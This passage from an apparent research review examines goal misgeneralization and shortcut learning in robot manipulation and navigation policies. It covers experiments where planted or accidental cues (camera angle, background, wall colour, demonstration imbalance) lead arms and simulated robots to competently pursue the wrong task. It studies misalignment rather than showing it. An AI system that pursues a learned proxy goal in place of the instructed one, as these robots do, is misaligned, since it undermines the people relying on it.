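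Their Proposition 3.1 puts a number on this. Let u stand for the factors that matter to the task, such as the instruction, and v for those that don't, such as the viewpoint. The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a factor that always has the same value and 2 for one with four equally likely values. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits of uncertainty about u that disappear once v is known. Xing and colleagues normalize it to run from 0, where the factors are unrelated, to 1, where each determines the other:

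Ī(u, v) = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

They then assume two sub-datasets of equal weight that share no tasks and no viewpoints, with u and v independent inside each. Under these assumptions,

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂)

The subscripts refer to the two sub-datasets. Within a sub-dataset, the viewpoint carries no information about the task, so it indicates only which sub-dataset a demonstration belongs to. The two are equally likely, so I(u, v) is exactly 1 bit. Combining the sub-datasets also adds 1 bit to the average entropy of each factor, so H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and the formula follows.

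If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, all four entropies are 0, so Ī = 1 and the viewpoint fully determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C = 8 and Ī drops to 1/3. The viewpoint still provides exactly 1 bit about the task, but that only narrows eight tasks to four. The policy has to get the other two bits from the instruction or the objects in view, and a policy that uses the instruction well enough to do that gains little from the viewpoint.

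The formula describes only the data. In the one-task case, the instruction identifies the task as well as the viewpoint does, so something else must explain why a network would rely on the viewpoint instead. Xing and colleagues point out that the sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment look very different from one another but have fairly similar instructions. In a linear model whose weights all start at zero, the first training update for a feature is proportional to how strongly it varies with the correct action. If the values of an irrelevant feature lie further apart, its first update is larger, and the model begins to rely on it sooner. They showed this only for a linear model, so it is a plausible hypothesis for a VLA.

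They also give an upper bound on Ī for overlapping sub-datasets, which is zero when the two share all their tasks and viewpoints. As stated, this bound is wrong, because two sub-datasets can share every task and viewpoint and still differ greatly in how often each one occurs. Suppose one sub-dataset has task A in 99% of its demonstrations and, independently, viewpoint A in 99%, while the other has the same proportions of task B and viewpoint B. The bound is zero, yet the viewpoint matches the task in 98% of all demonstrations. A few exceptions may help a network learn to read the instruction, but they don't remove the correlation between task and viewpoint.

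### Camera angles in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested the argument in LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated Franka arm. In each of the ten tasks they used, the arm picks up a bowl from a different starting position and puts it on a plate. They split the tasks into two groups, each with its own range of camera angles, and trained on 200 demonstrations per task. For the test, they showed each group's bowl positions from the other group's angles.

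They had also removed a second bowl, so there was only one to pick up. A policy that relied on the camera angle would therefore reach for a place with no bowl, much as the mouse in the maze ran to the corner after the cheese had moved.

The experiment tested three policies. One was a diffusion policy that received no instruction; this type of policy produces a movement by refining random numbers step by step. The others were MiniVLA, a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters, and π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets. When the viewpoint ranges were narrow enough or far enough apart, all three, even the pretrained π0, relied completely on the camera angle and had a success rate of zero.

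Adding viewpoints could make the problem worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success in the crossed test fell to zero. The change had split two large groups into ten small ones, each with a camera angle that identified a single task.

In a later study, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used camera angles between 10° and 25° for five LIBERO tasks and between 55° and 70° for the other five during training. Their ordinary VLA, trained only to copy actions, succeeded in 68% of trials with the familiar angles. When they swapped the two groups' angles, it succeeded in none and had a shortcut degree of 0.73. As a control for unfamiliar viewpoints, they also tested each group of tasks from a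 midpoint angle that neither group had used in training, and the model succeeded in 22% of those trials.

The policy lost about two thirds of its success at the midpoint angle, even though that angle does not clearly point to the wrong group of tasks. Some of that loss may come from confusion between the two groups, but some probably comes from reduced skill at an unfamiliar viewpoint. Even a policy that aimed at the right bowl in every crossed trial would probably have missed it often. The zero success rate therefore overstates how much of the failure comes from a wrong goal, and the shortcut degree is the better measure.

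### Camera angles on physical arms

For a physical version, Xing and colleagues used a PIPER, a small arm made by AgileX, with a camera on either side. The arm had to put a bag of tissues or a bag of snacks on a plate. Both bags lay on the table in every demonstration, but all 20 demonstrations of moving the tissues came from the left camera and all 20 of moving the snacks came from the right. After fine-tuning on these recordings, π0 had a shortcut degree of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.2 when the researchers swapped the cameras.

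With ten trials for each of the two swapped combinations, that is 4 successes in 20. The shortcut degree includes half points for unclear behaviour, so it does not translate directly into a number of trials. If no successful trial received a half point, the arm clearly went for the wrong bag in between 8 and 12 trials. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 6% to 44%.

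The arm reached a shortcut degree of 0.8 in a second test, with a banana and a watermelon in place of the bags. Here both the camera and the background varied with the task, since the banana demonstrations had a yellow tablecloth and the watermelon demonstrations had none. Another change was that each demonstration had only one fruit on the table, so the policy never had to choose between them until the test, when both were present. The higher score may reflect the stronger cue, the lack of practice in choosing, or both.

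Kim and colleagues used camera angle as the misleading cue in an experiment with a UR5e arm. The robot had to point at a cup or place a die. In training, with 50 demonstrations per task, red targets were always seen from the left and blue ones from the right. When the views were swapped, their ordinary VLA followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and acted on the target paired with that viewpoint in training in 47.2%. The remaining 23% or so failed in other ways. Kim and colleagues don't state how many trials they ran, so the precision of these figures is unclear.

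Neither group reports how well its physical policy did on familiar combinations of these tasks. This leaves a gap in the evidence for goal misgeneralization, because the results show that the arm chose the wrong target but not how competently it usually handles either one. Other tests offer indirect evidence of skill in both cases. The UR5e policy succeeded in 84.1% of trials on three other tasks with no visual changes, and π0 on the PIPER arm reached 75% in the swapped test once the training data included a third object seen from both cameras.

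### A cup, a towel and two similar models

Gerigk and colleagues did measure performance under familiar conditions. Their physical robot, a two-armed ALOHA, had to place a cup on a left or right target. In one version of the experiment, the cup's colour was the only cue. In every demonstration, a purple cup went to the left and a green cup to the right. The other version added a blue towel behind the purple cup and kept the ordinary table behind the green one. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations per task, then trained SmolVLA and a variant, SmolVLA-V1, which uses an earlier version of SmolVLA's vision-language model.

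The researchers ran 40 familiar and 40 crossed trials for each policy and counted the arm that gripped the cup as the policy's choice. Since no trial could count as both a success and a shortcut, readers can calculate from the published figures how often the robot did neither.

| Planted cue | Model | Success in familiar trials | Success in crossed trials | Followed the cue | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
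| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Cup colour and background | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% | 25% |
| Cup colour and background | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The bottom row is the clearest physical counterpart to CoinRun in these experiments. SmolVLA-V1 never failed a familiar trial, and in all 40 crossed trials it reached for the cup with the arm that matched the colours. For that one trained policy, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate starts at about 91%. Poor perception of an unfamiliar scene cannot explain the result, because the robot saw a green cup on an ordinary table, as in training, and only the instruction had changed. Gerigk and colleagues scored only the grasp, but a policy that ignored the instruction would have been in the same situation as in a familiar trial, where SmolVLA-V1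 always completed the task.

This design can't distinguish following the cue from ignoring the instruction, since a policy with no language input would also score 100%. One could therefore describe SmolVLA-V1 as a robot that never learned that the words matter, rather than one that learned to sort cups by colour. The difference doesn't matter under Shah and colleagues' definition, which concerns which goal the behaviour is consistent with, but it may matter to someone who wants to repair the robot.

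The other rows show both kinds of failure in the same policies. In each, the robot failed without following the cue in about a quarter of crossed trials, compared with at most 5% of familiar trials. All of SmolVLA's failures with cup colour alone were of this kind. These policies had more trouble carrying out the right task when conditions were slightly unusual, even though they had seen both cups and practised both movements.

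### What the spread says about models and data

The two models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone cannot explain why one followed the combined cue in 27.5% of crossed trials and the other in 100%. Gerigk and colleagues found an even larger difference in the RoboTwin simulator. A two-armed robot had to move a cube from the centre to a blue mat on the left or a red mat on the right. They generated 200 demonstrations of each task, with a brown background for the left and a white one for the right, and trained each model three times.

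SmolVLA-V1, π0 and its successor π0.5 averaged 90% to 97% success in familiar trials. In the crossed trials, 120 per model, all three used the arm that matched the background every time. SmolVLA never did so, but it completed only 5% of the crossed trials, compared with 98% of the familiar ones. Its failures were almost entirely in execution, as in the camera-angle test.

It is less certain what protected SmolVLA, but Gerigk and colleagues stress the choice of vision-language model. When they replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with several others in the LIBERO camera-angle test, shortcuts generally became more common, especially with PaliGemma, the model inside π0. The shortcut rate was also high with Qwen2.5-VL, the best of the candidates on general benchmarks, so a developer can't avoid shortcuts simply by picking the model with the best scores.

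However, results from another variant, SmolVLA-VLM, point to a different cause. It has the same vision-language model as SmolVLA, but the part that produces movements starts from random weights instead of weights trained on robot data. In RoboTwin, this variant followed the background in every crossed trial, so the vision-language model was not enough to prevent the failure there. Earlier training on robot data apparently explains why SmolVLA did better.

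This also makes the physical comparison harder to interpret. SmolVLA's movement component learned to work with its own vision-language model. Gerigk and colleagues do not say whether SmolVLA-V1 received equivalent robot pretraining, so the two may differ in more than the vision-language model. Robot pretraining does not guarantee protection either, since π0 and π0.5 have had far more of it and followed the background every time.

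The data still matter a great deal. Adding the towel raised the shortcut rate of both physical models, from 0% to 27.5% in one and from 17.5% to 100% in the other. This fits the idea that networks pick up large visual differences first, since a background fills much more of the image than a cup does. The researchers trained only one physical policy per condition, and shortcut rates varied widely between training runs in simulation, so the smaller increase could partly be chance, though the larger one is harder to explain that way.

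This fits Langosco and colleagues' view that the outcome depends on a model's inductive biases as well as its data. A shortcut rate measured on one VLA is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another, even when both are trained on the same recordings.

### A book pulled the wrong way

In most of these tests the instruction defines the right task, but *CUPID* (2025) describes a physical experiment in which the scene defines it. A Franka arm had to take a particular book from a shelf. It could pull the book out horizontally if nothing lay on top, but had to pull vertically if another book was stacked on it. In the demonstrations, a white background went together with the horizontal pull.

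The researchers tested a diffusion policy with the same white background, slightly varying the number and position of the other books. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally even though a book lay on top, and that book fell. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the general method behind the diagnosis, which uses influence functions to trace a policy's successes and failures to individual demonstrations. Here it identified horizontal pulls in front of a white background, and success rose to 84% after the researchers rebalanced the data.

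The bookshelf test is more like CoinRun than the cup test is in that the policy could see everything it needed to act correctly. But it is debatable whether the robot had a wrong goal, since it still went for the right book and chose the wrong way to get it out. If the goal was to remove the book without disturbing the others, a smooth horizontal pull achieves something else, but if it was just to get the book, the robot misjudged the method. The 44% figure doesn't settle this, because it does not distinguish trials with the wrong pull from those where the arm fumbled.

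Changing a background is not enough to reveal a wrong goal. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a physical two-armed robot on recordings with little visual variety. In 20 trials per condition, π0 picked up a toy 40% of the time in the familiar setting and 5% of the time in front of a new background, while a diffusion policy fell from 55% to zero. They attribute these drops to shortcut learning, and the policies may well have depended on the old background. But the new background had never accompanied another task, so there was no particular wrong task for the robot to carry out, and an arm that did nothing coherent would also have a success rate of zero.

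### What a planted cue can prove

One could object that the researchers built the failure into these experiments. If there are only two tasks and the cue matches the task in every demonstration, a network can learn to pick the right task from the cue alone. If it then ignores the instruction, that might be weak evidence about robots trained without a planted cue.

The same objection applies to the games. CoinRun's designers created their correlation unintentionally, but it was as complete as the one between the towel and the purple cup. The agent could succeed in training without tracking the coin, just as SmolVLA-V1 could succeed without using the words. Anyone who accepts CoinRun as a demonstration that the failure is possible should accept the cup experiment too.

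A planted cue lets a model learn the wrong goal, and the test measures whether it did. The objection goes too far if it implies that the result was a foregone conclusion. Of five models trained on the same RoboTwin demonstrations, only SmolVLA never followed the background. It also never followed cup colour when that was the only cue.

The objection is right about frequency. Xing and colleagues chose their simulated camera angles to find the range where policies switch from the intended task to the shortcut, so the proportion of settings that failed can't be generalized. Gerigk and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only pairs of tasks. In the physical tests with written instructions, the cue always matched the task. The keys-and-chests game showed that an agent can adopt a proxy that matches the goal less reliably, but these physical tests don't show how many exceptions it would take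 for an arm to start following the instruction.

Still, the conditions are plausible. A company adapting a pretrained VLA to its own work might record a few dozen demonstrations of one task at one bench, then a few dozen of another task at a different bench. The resulting data would be much like the data in the PIPER experiment. Xing and colleagues counted 182,158 tasks in Open X-Embodiment, and only 165 of them appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

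Some individual sub-datasets also contain accidental cues. In one that a Berkeley laboratory recorded with a UR5 arm, the background changed over time as people moved about, and the tasks changed over the same periods. A sub-dataset from Carnegie Mellon consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. A third, called Language Table, was harmless because only the lighting changed, independently of the task. Proposition 3.1 assumes that tasks and irrelevant factors are independent within each sub-dataset. The first two sub-datasets violate that assumption, so the correlation there is stronger than the formula implies.

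There is less evidence on whether policies exploit such accidental cues. Xing and colleagues instructed three generalist policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in the SIMPLER simulator, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another. Nobody had planted a cue, so this is closer to the original CoinRun result than any of the physical experiments are. When the researchers fine-tuned π0 on 242 successful runs from simulated versions of the same two sub-datasets, it had a shortcut degree of 1.0 in the crossed test.

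Xing and colleagues give no trial count for the Coke example. It shows that an unplanted correlation can mislead a policy, but not which correlation did, because the two sub-datasets differ in robot, camera, table and objects. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify the specific correlations that policies trained on such large collections rely on.

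## Ordinary manipulation policies given changed instructions or rearranged objects

The three generalist policies picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel, which shows that the failure can arise without a planted cue. Larger experiments from 2026 help show how often it does. Researchers took policies trained on ordinary demonstrations, changed the instruction or moved the objects, and recorded what the arm did. Simulated arms usually carried out a task from their training. There is much less evidence from physical robots, and the results are more mixed.

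### Simulated arms fall back on familiar tasks

Chen and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, on four groups of tasks in LIBERO-PRO. They used the published versions of both models, already fine-tuned on the original tasks. The table gives the range of success rates across the four groups, with 500 simulated trials for each group and condition.

| Condition | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
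|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 92–99% | 89–96% |
| Reworded instruction | 91–99% | 88–98% |
| Changed appearance of objects | 67–98% | 55–93% |
| Swapped positions | 9–47% | 0–2% |
| New task requested | 11–53% | 9–51% |

Both models performed far better under the nuisance changes in the second and third rows than under the counterfactual changes in the last two. In a separate set of 381 labelled trials, π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour in 264 (69%). It did the original task in 200 of these, did another task from its training in 59, and combined parts of several tasks in 5. It did what the changed instruction or scene required, at least approximately, in 101 trials (27%), and showed no coherent behaviour in 16 (4%).

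The 69% depends on which changes the researchers chose to include, because the results varied enormously from one kind to another.

| Change | Trials | Original task | Other known task or mixture | Required behaviour | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New destination for the bowl | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Target swapped with another object | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
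| One of two target objects replaced | 30 | 24 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Several parts of the instruction changed | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Target moved slightly | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| New description of the target's location | 60 | 1 | 7 | 47 | 5 |

In the last two rows, the familiar behaviour could still be correct or nearly so. Excluding those 90 trials raises the share of familiar behaviour to 87% and lowers the share of correct behaviour to 10%. These figures better reflect how the policies respond when a change requires different behaviour.

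The two annotators agreed well on what counted as familiar behaviour, so one person's judgment is unlikely to explain the result. GR00T-N1.7 behaved similarly in the same 381 situations, with 73% familiar behaviour and 14% correct behaviour. It collapsed more often, in 13% of trials overall and 27.5% of those in LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks that share one scene. These capability failures were still less common overall than familiar behaviour.

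*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench, another simulated benchmark. The arm had to put a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers changed the instruction to name another fruit in the scene, the arm still reached for the original one in all 10 trials. When they kept the instruction but swapped the target with another object, the arm grasped the target in only 3 of 18 trials.

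The score in the second test rises only when the arm grasps the right fruit, so an arm that reached for the right fruit and fumbled would count as a failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore treat 3 in 18 as a lower bound on how often the policy followed its instruction. The first test doesn't have this weakness. The VLABench demonstrations also varied the objects and prompts from scene to scene, which makes it more surprising that the fruit's name had no visible effect on the arm.

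### Whether the scene or the wording selects the task

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes a robot's choice of the wrong familiar task to what the camera sees. The mechanism is the same as with the planted backgrounds, except that here the scene is linked to the task because people usually record only a few tasks in any one scene.

Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps the familiar LIBERO scenes but gives the robot a different task that is feasible there. It has 50 such tasks, each with 50 simulated trials. Fang and colleagues recorded which object the gripper touched and which task the robot completed. A single trial could count as a touch for both objects.

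| Model | Touched instructed object | Completed instructed task | Touched familiar object | Completed familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

All four models touched the familiar object more often than the instructed one. π0.5 also finished the familiar task much more reliably once it had touched the object, so counting only completed tasks overstates its preference for the familiar object. The familiar task accounts for 82% of the tasks π0.5 completed, but the familiar object accounts for only 68% of its touches.

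Fang and colleagues also ran the original LIBERO tasks with no instruction. On average, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials and π0.5 in 51.7%, but π0 succeeded in only 18.5%. In LIBERO-Goal, where the task can't be inferred from the scene, all three succeeded in about 10% of trials or fewer.

Chen and colleagues disagree that policies simply ignore language. When they changed several parts of an instruction in LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 switched to another known task in 21 of 30 trials. Changing the instruction would not have affected a policy that ignored it. In their account, the instruction retrieves a familiar movement, which the robot carries out using its cameras, but the policy does not combine the words with the scene to work out a new action.

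The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Where the scene identifies the task, as in most of LIBERO, a policy can do well in training by relying on the scene. In LIBERO-Goal, it has to use the words, but it can succeed by matching them to the nearest of ten known instructions. In both cases, the policy has learned a proxy that was good enough for its training data, and the data determined which proxy it learned.

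### Whether the arms could have done the right task

Fang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether a robot that attempts the wrong task is able to do the right one. In the 15 LIBERO-CF tasks that involve background objects from the original scenes, they removed the familiar object and kept the instruction the same. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4% without retraining, so it must have been able to do the instructed task in many of the trials it failed with the familiar object present. The average success rate across π0.5, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT doubled from 20% to 40%.

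Choosing the wrong goal can't explain all of the remaining failures. Even without the familiar object, π0.5 failed in almost half of trials and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 14.4%. Some of these robots probably pursued the wrong goal in scenes where they also lacked the skill to achieve the right one.

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tried to measure a robot arm's skill at grasping separately from its choice of object. In the ManiSkill simulator, the arm had to grasp one of five named objects, such as an apple or a mug. Over 100 trials per condition, they recorded how often it grasped the right object, how often it grasped any object, and how often its gripper ended up within 5 cm of the right one.

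In their clearest test, each object appeared in three of five table regions during training and in the other two during testing. SmolVLA had seen every object and every region, but not these combinations. With familiar combinations, the robot ended near the right object in every trial and grasped it in 44%. With new combinations, it ended near the right object in 2% of trials and never grasped it, but grasped a different object in 31%.

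An arm that went to one of the five regions at random would end up near the right object about 20% of the time. SmolVLA did so only 2% of the time, which suggests that it was heading for the regions where it had learned to expect that object. This is an inference, because the scores don't record which region the arm chose. The arm also lost some skill, since it had grasped something in 57% of trials with familiar combinations.

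In the same experiments, when the five objects could be anywhere on the table, in training as well as in the test, SmolVLA grasped the right one in only 2% of trials. Most of the trouble seems to be that the arm couldn't reliably find and grasp an object in an arbitrary place, because success was still only 15% with a single object on the table and nothing to select. Emukpere and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor selection because success rose from 2% to 15%, but that rise is weaker evidence than they take it to be. Even when the objects stayed within regions of 8 by 12 cm, SmolVLA ended near the right object in 93% of trials but grasped it in only 37%.

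### Instructions that change midway

*DERAIL* (2026) tested policies in simulation by changing the instruction during the movement. When the instruction changed, the researchers discarded any actions the policy had already planned, so that it would not carry them out. In a test based on LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the new task in 90% of trials when the change came after 10 steps, but in only 34.4% when it came after 25. In a test based on the CALVIN benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 5.8% of trials when the change came between steps 15 and 21. The other four policies also did worse with later changes, though LingBot-VA still succeeded in 58.9% of LIBERO-Goal trials when the change came after 25 steps.

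The researchers call the failure "trajectory hijacking". In one example, the arm is about to grasp a bowl when the instruction changes to turning on the stove, but the arm continues with the bowl. Several policies completed a wrong task this way, but the term also covers an arm that only drifts towards the old task without completing any task. The success rates above don't separate these two outcomes.

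Part of the decline may also reflect a lack of skill. No ordinary demonstration of turning on the stove starts with the gripper next to the bowl, so the robot may not know how to get from there to the stove. But when the researchers added a correction that pushed the running policy's movements away from those of competing tasks, π0.5's success in the CALVIN test rose from 5.8% to 54.6% without retraining, so the policy already had much of the necessary skill.

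They also fine-tuned a policy to follow the instruction "remain still". When they switched to this instruction with the gripper already close to an object, the policy often still grasped it. Staying still takes hardly any motor skill, so clumsiness is a poor explanation. But the robot may not have been pursuing a goal, since it may have continued a movement triggered by the camera image.

### What physical arms did

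Chen and colleagues also trained π0.5 for a physical UR5e arm. They guided the arm by hand to record 400 demonstrations, all with the same arrangement of four objects and a box. The instruction was to pick up a named object, such as a Coke can or a coffee can, and put it in the box.

| Condition on the physical UR5e | Successes |
|---|---|
| Familiar arrangement | 40/40 |
| Reworded instruction | 19/20 |
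| Changed appearance of a can or the box | 9/10 |
| Objects and box in new positions | 3/40 |
| Unfamiliar can in new positions | 0/10 |
| Coke can and coffee can swapped | 4/20 |

The contrast between nuisance and counterfactual changes is at least as sharp here as in simulation. Another policy, trained on a quarter as many demonstrations, did about as badly in new positions, succeeding in 1 of 50 trials compared with 3 of 50, so adding more similar demonstrations made no clear difference. A policy trained on several arrangements succeeded in 35 of 40 trials in the new positions, which shows that they were within the arm's reach.

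But these are only success rates. Chen and colleagues labelled the behaviour of the simulated arms but not the physical one, a UR5e, for which they specify only that a partial grasp counted as a failure. The arm would have scored zero whether it put the wrong can in the box, closed its gripper on empty air or knocked over the right can. The 37 failures in new positions could easily have come from a lack of skill, since the policy had never practised reaching those positions.

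The failures with the swapped cans are harder to explain that way. The policy had practised grasping at both places and had handled both cans, but never with the cans swapped. If it reached for the requested can's usual place, it would have found the other can there and could easily have put that one in the box. That would be a physical case of goal misgeneralization with no planted cue. This is a reasonable guess about the 16 failures, but the published results can't confirm it.

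Fang and colleagues recorded what a physical arm reached for. They fine-tuned π0.5 for a Franka arm on scenes with three possible tasks. In most scenes, they gave 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of the other two. They then ran 10 trials per instruction, varying the positions of the objects. The table shows the instructions that had only one demonstration, in four scenes where the tasks differed by the object to pick up.

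| Instructed object | Object with 20 demonstrations | Went for instructed object | Went for object with 20 demonstrations | Went for third object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprite can | Coke can | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fanta can | Coke can | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Mustard | Tape | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Pringles | Tape | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Left cup | Middle cup | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Right cup | Middle cup | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Corn can on plate | Corn can on table | 8 | 0 | 2 |
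| Corn can in bowl | Corn can on table | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In total, the arm went for the right object in 51 of 80 trials and for the object it had practiced with most in 19. This is much better than in the simulated tests, but the two aren't directly comparable because this policy had at least one demonstration of every task in the table. The pretrained π0.5 also seems to have kept much of its ability to tell a Sprite from a Coke.

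The three identical white cups are the exception. When told to take the left or right cup, the arm took the middle one in 15 of 20 trials and picked it up successfully every time. The correct cup would have required the same grip. This is probably the best physical evidence that an arm can competently do the wrong thing without a planted cue, although it comes from one scene and the researchers chose the imbalance of 20 demonstrations to one. They consider that imbalance realistic because users tend to record one main task.

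The arm completed the pick-up in all 19 trials in which it wrongly went for the well-practised object, but in only 31 of the 51 in which it went for the right one. It therefore looked more competent when it chose the wrong object, and often lacked the skill to complete the right task.

However, the arm's wrong choices did not always favor familiar tasks. With the corn cans, it never mistakenly took the one on the table, which had 20 demonstrations, but it did confuse the plate and the bowl. That looks more like trouble understanding the words or telling the two places apart than a bias towards a familiar task.

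The cup experiment also bears on how many exceptions a policy needs before it starts following the instruction, which the crossed tests left open. In this scene, 2 of 22 demonstrations contradicted the rule "take the middle cup", and the arm mostly followed the rule anyway. Fang and colleagues then varied the number of exceptions. With no demonstrations of the left and right cups, the arm failed in all 10 trials for each. With two demonstrations of each, it succeeded in 4 of 10 trials for the left cup and 2 of 10 for the right. Two demonstrations each of putting a cup on a plate and in a basket were enough for 8 successes in 10. The comparison is rough, with ten trials per figure, but a few exceptions clearly help more with some distinctions than with others.

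A longer task produced a different kind of error. The 20 demonstrations showed the arm putting an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction was only to put the apple on the tray, the arm added the banana in 8 of 10 trials. When the instruction reversed the order, the arm still began with the apple in 4 of 10.

### Replaying a movement or pursuing a goal

One objection to results like the apple and banana is that the robot is replaying a stored movement rather than pursuing a goal. Each simulated LIBERO-Goal task had 50 demonstrations, most of them very similar, so a policy could do well in training by storing one typical movement per task.

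If robot arms are like the Procgen agents that only memorized a fixed sequence of levels, the results in this area count as capability failures, even though the arms move smoothly.

Chen and colleagues' simulated trials rule out the simplest version of the objection, that the policy replays a movement. When they moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 trials. A replayed movement would have closed the gripper at the old position. More importantly, in all nine trials described earlier, in which another object had taken the target's place, π0.5 also followed that wrong object when it was moved the same distance.

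This answer applies only to a narrow range of conditions. Nine trials out of nine are compatible with a true rate as low as 66%, and they all come from one policy, one group of tasks and a simulator. A shift of 10 cm is also small compared with the rearrangements that make these policies fail. The physical UR5e almost never succeeded when the objects were in entirely new positions, and SmolVLA lost track of objects that moved to an unfamiliar region of the table. An arm may adjust well to small shifts around a familiar position but be unable to adjust to larger ones.

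In the physical cup experiment, Fang and colleagues moved the objects between trials, and the arm still picked up the middle cup in all 15 trials in which it wrongly went for it. A fixed movement would probably have missed the cup in some of these trials, but it isn't clear how far the objects were moved, so this is weaker evidence than a measured shift would be.

"Pick up whatever is in the usual place and finish the usual task" would count as a goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, as long as the changes are small. A sceptic could still object that an arm which corrects its aim towards whatever is near the usual place is only following a fixed rule, like a device in Langosco and colleagues' test. But "move right" is also a fixed rule, and Langosco and colleagues treat it as a learned goal. The evidence of competence is narrower for these arms, however, because they have shown it only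 within a few centimetres of what they practised, while the CoinRun agent showed it across an endless supply of new levels.

Most of these results also come from π0.5 after fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test generalist policies without such fine-tuning, and newer or more broadly trained models may behave differently. A simple and useful next test on the physical arm would be to swap the two cans on the UR5e's table, shift them both by 10 cm and record which one the gripper reaches for.

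## Navigation robots and policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation

The robot arms in the experiments so far learned by imitation, while the mouse that ran to the empty corner of its maze learned by reinforcement learning. The closest physical equivalent to the mouse experiment would be to train a robot by reinforcement learning to reach an object that is always in the same place, then move the object and test the robot. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on hardware, or a physical version of CoinRun. Several laboratories have done the training but not the test. The closest evidence on what happens when the goal and its proxy no longer coincide comes from a simulated robot in a house with painted walls, and from a physical robot that learned by imitation.

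### Robots that trained with a fixed goal

The best match for the training half of the game demonstrations is *OffWorld Gym* (Kumar, Lanier and colleagues, 2019), in which a small wheeled robot trained in a 3 by 4 m enclosure made to look like the surface of the Moon. The robot began each episode at a random position and heading, and it earned a reward when it came within 40 cm of a monolith in the middle. "Go to the monolith" and "go to the middle" therefore required the same actions. Kumar and colleagues wanted to show that a physical robot could learn the task, so they published learning curves but no test with the monolith somewhere else. The robot might well have passed such a test, because the monolith stands out in the depth images that the policies used, while locating the middle requires combining distances to several walls.

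The robot in *DayDreamer* (2022) learned within two hours to drive to a fixed location using only camera images. Its reward depended on the distance to that location, so the location was the intended goal, not a proxy. *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a physical robot with two targets, a door and a microwave. Moving the microwave would have been a simple way to test whether the robot had learned to go to the microwave or to the place where it usually stood.

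A policy can almost certainly learn a fixed location. In the simulated mazes of *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018), agents trained on one map with a fixed goal took nearly the shortest path to it from any starting point, because they had learned its location during training.

The test may be missing because people who want a useful robot vary its goals from the start. A robot trained that way has no single location to go to by default. In *Visual Navigation in Real-World Indoor Environments Using End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the robot received a picture of its target and reached it in 87% of trials over 30 random pairs of start and target.

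### Finding the kitchen by its red walls

In object-goal navigation, a robot has to find a named kind of object, such as a fridge, in an unfamiliar building. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot in 20 three-room houses. They deliberately made wall colour a cue to room type, with red walls in every kitchen, green in every bedroom and blue in every living room. Objects of the same kind looked identical, and the houses had no windows or wall decorations, so the tests could vary only the wall colours. To succeed, the robot had to get close to the object, have it in view and issue a "done" command.

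In new layouts with the familiar colours, the robot succeeded in 68% of episodes. Repainting only the room that contained the target reduced success to 30%. A second version of the policy dropped from 45% to 14%. Each test had 1,080 episodes, so these differences are not due to chance.

The drop alone shows only that the robot depended on the colour. Repainting the kitchen leaves no red room in the house, so a robot that looks for red walls has no particular wrong room to go to. Hoftijzer and colleagues therefore also tested what they call deceptive changes, in which the kitchen loses its red walls and another room gets them. Success fell further, but the episodes were shorter than when no room was red, whereas a lost robot would be expected to wander for longer. The researchers suggest that the robot drove straight to the colour it had learned, searched that room and gave up. In one of their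 examples, the target was in the bedroom, but the robot entered a living room with green walls and ended the episode when a sofa came into view.

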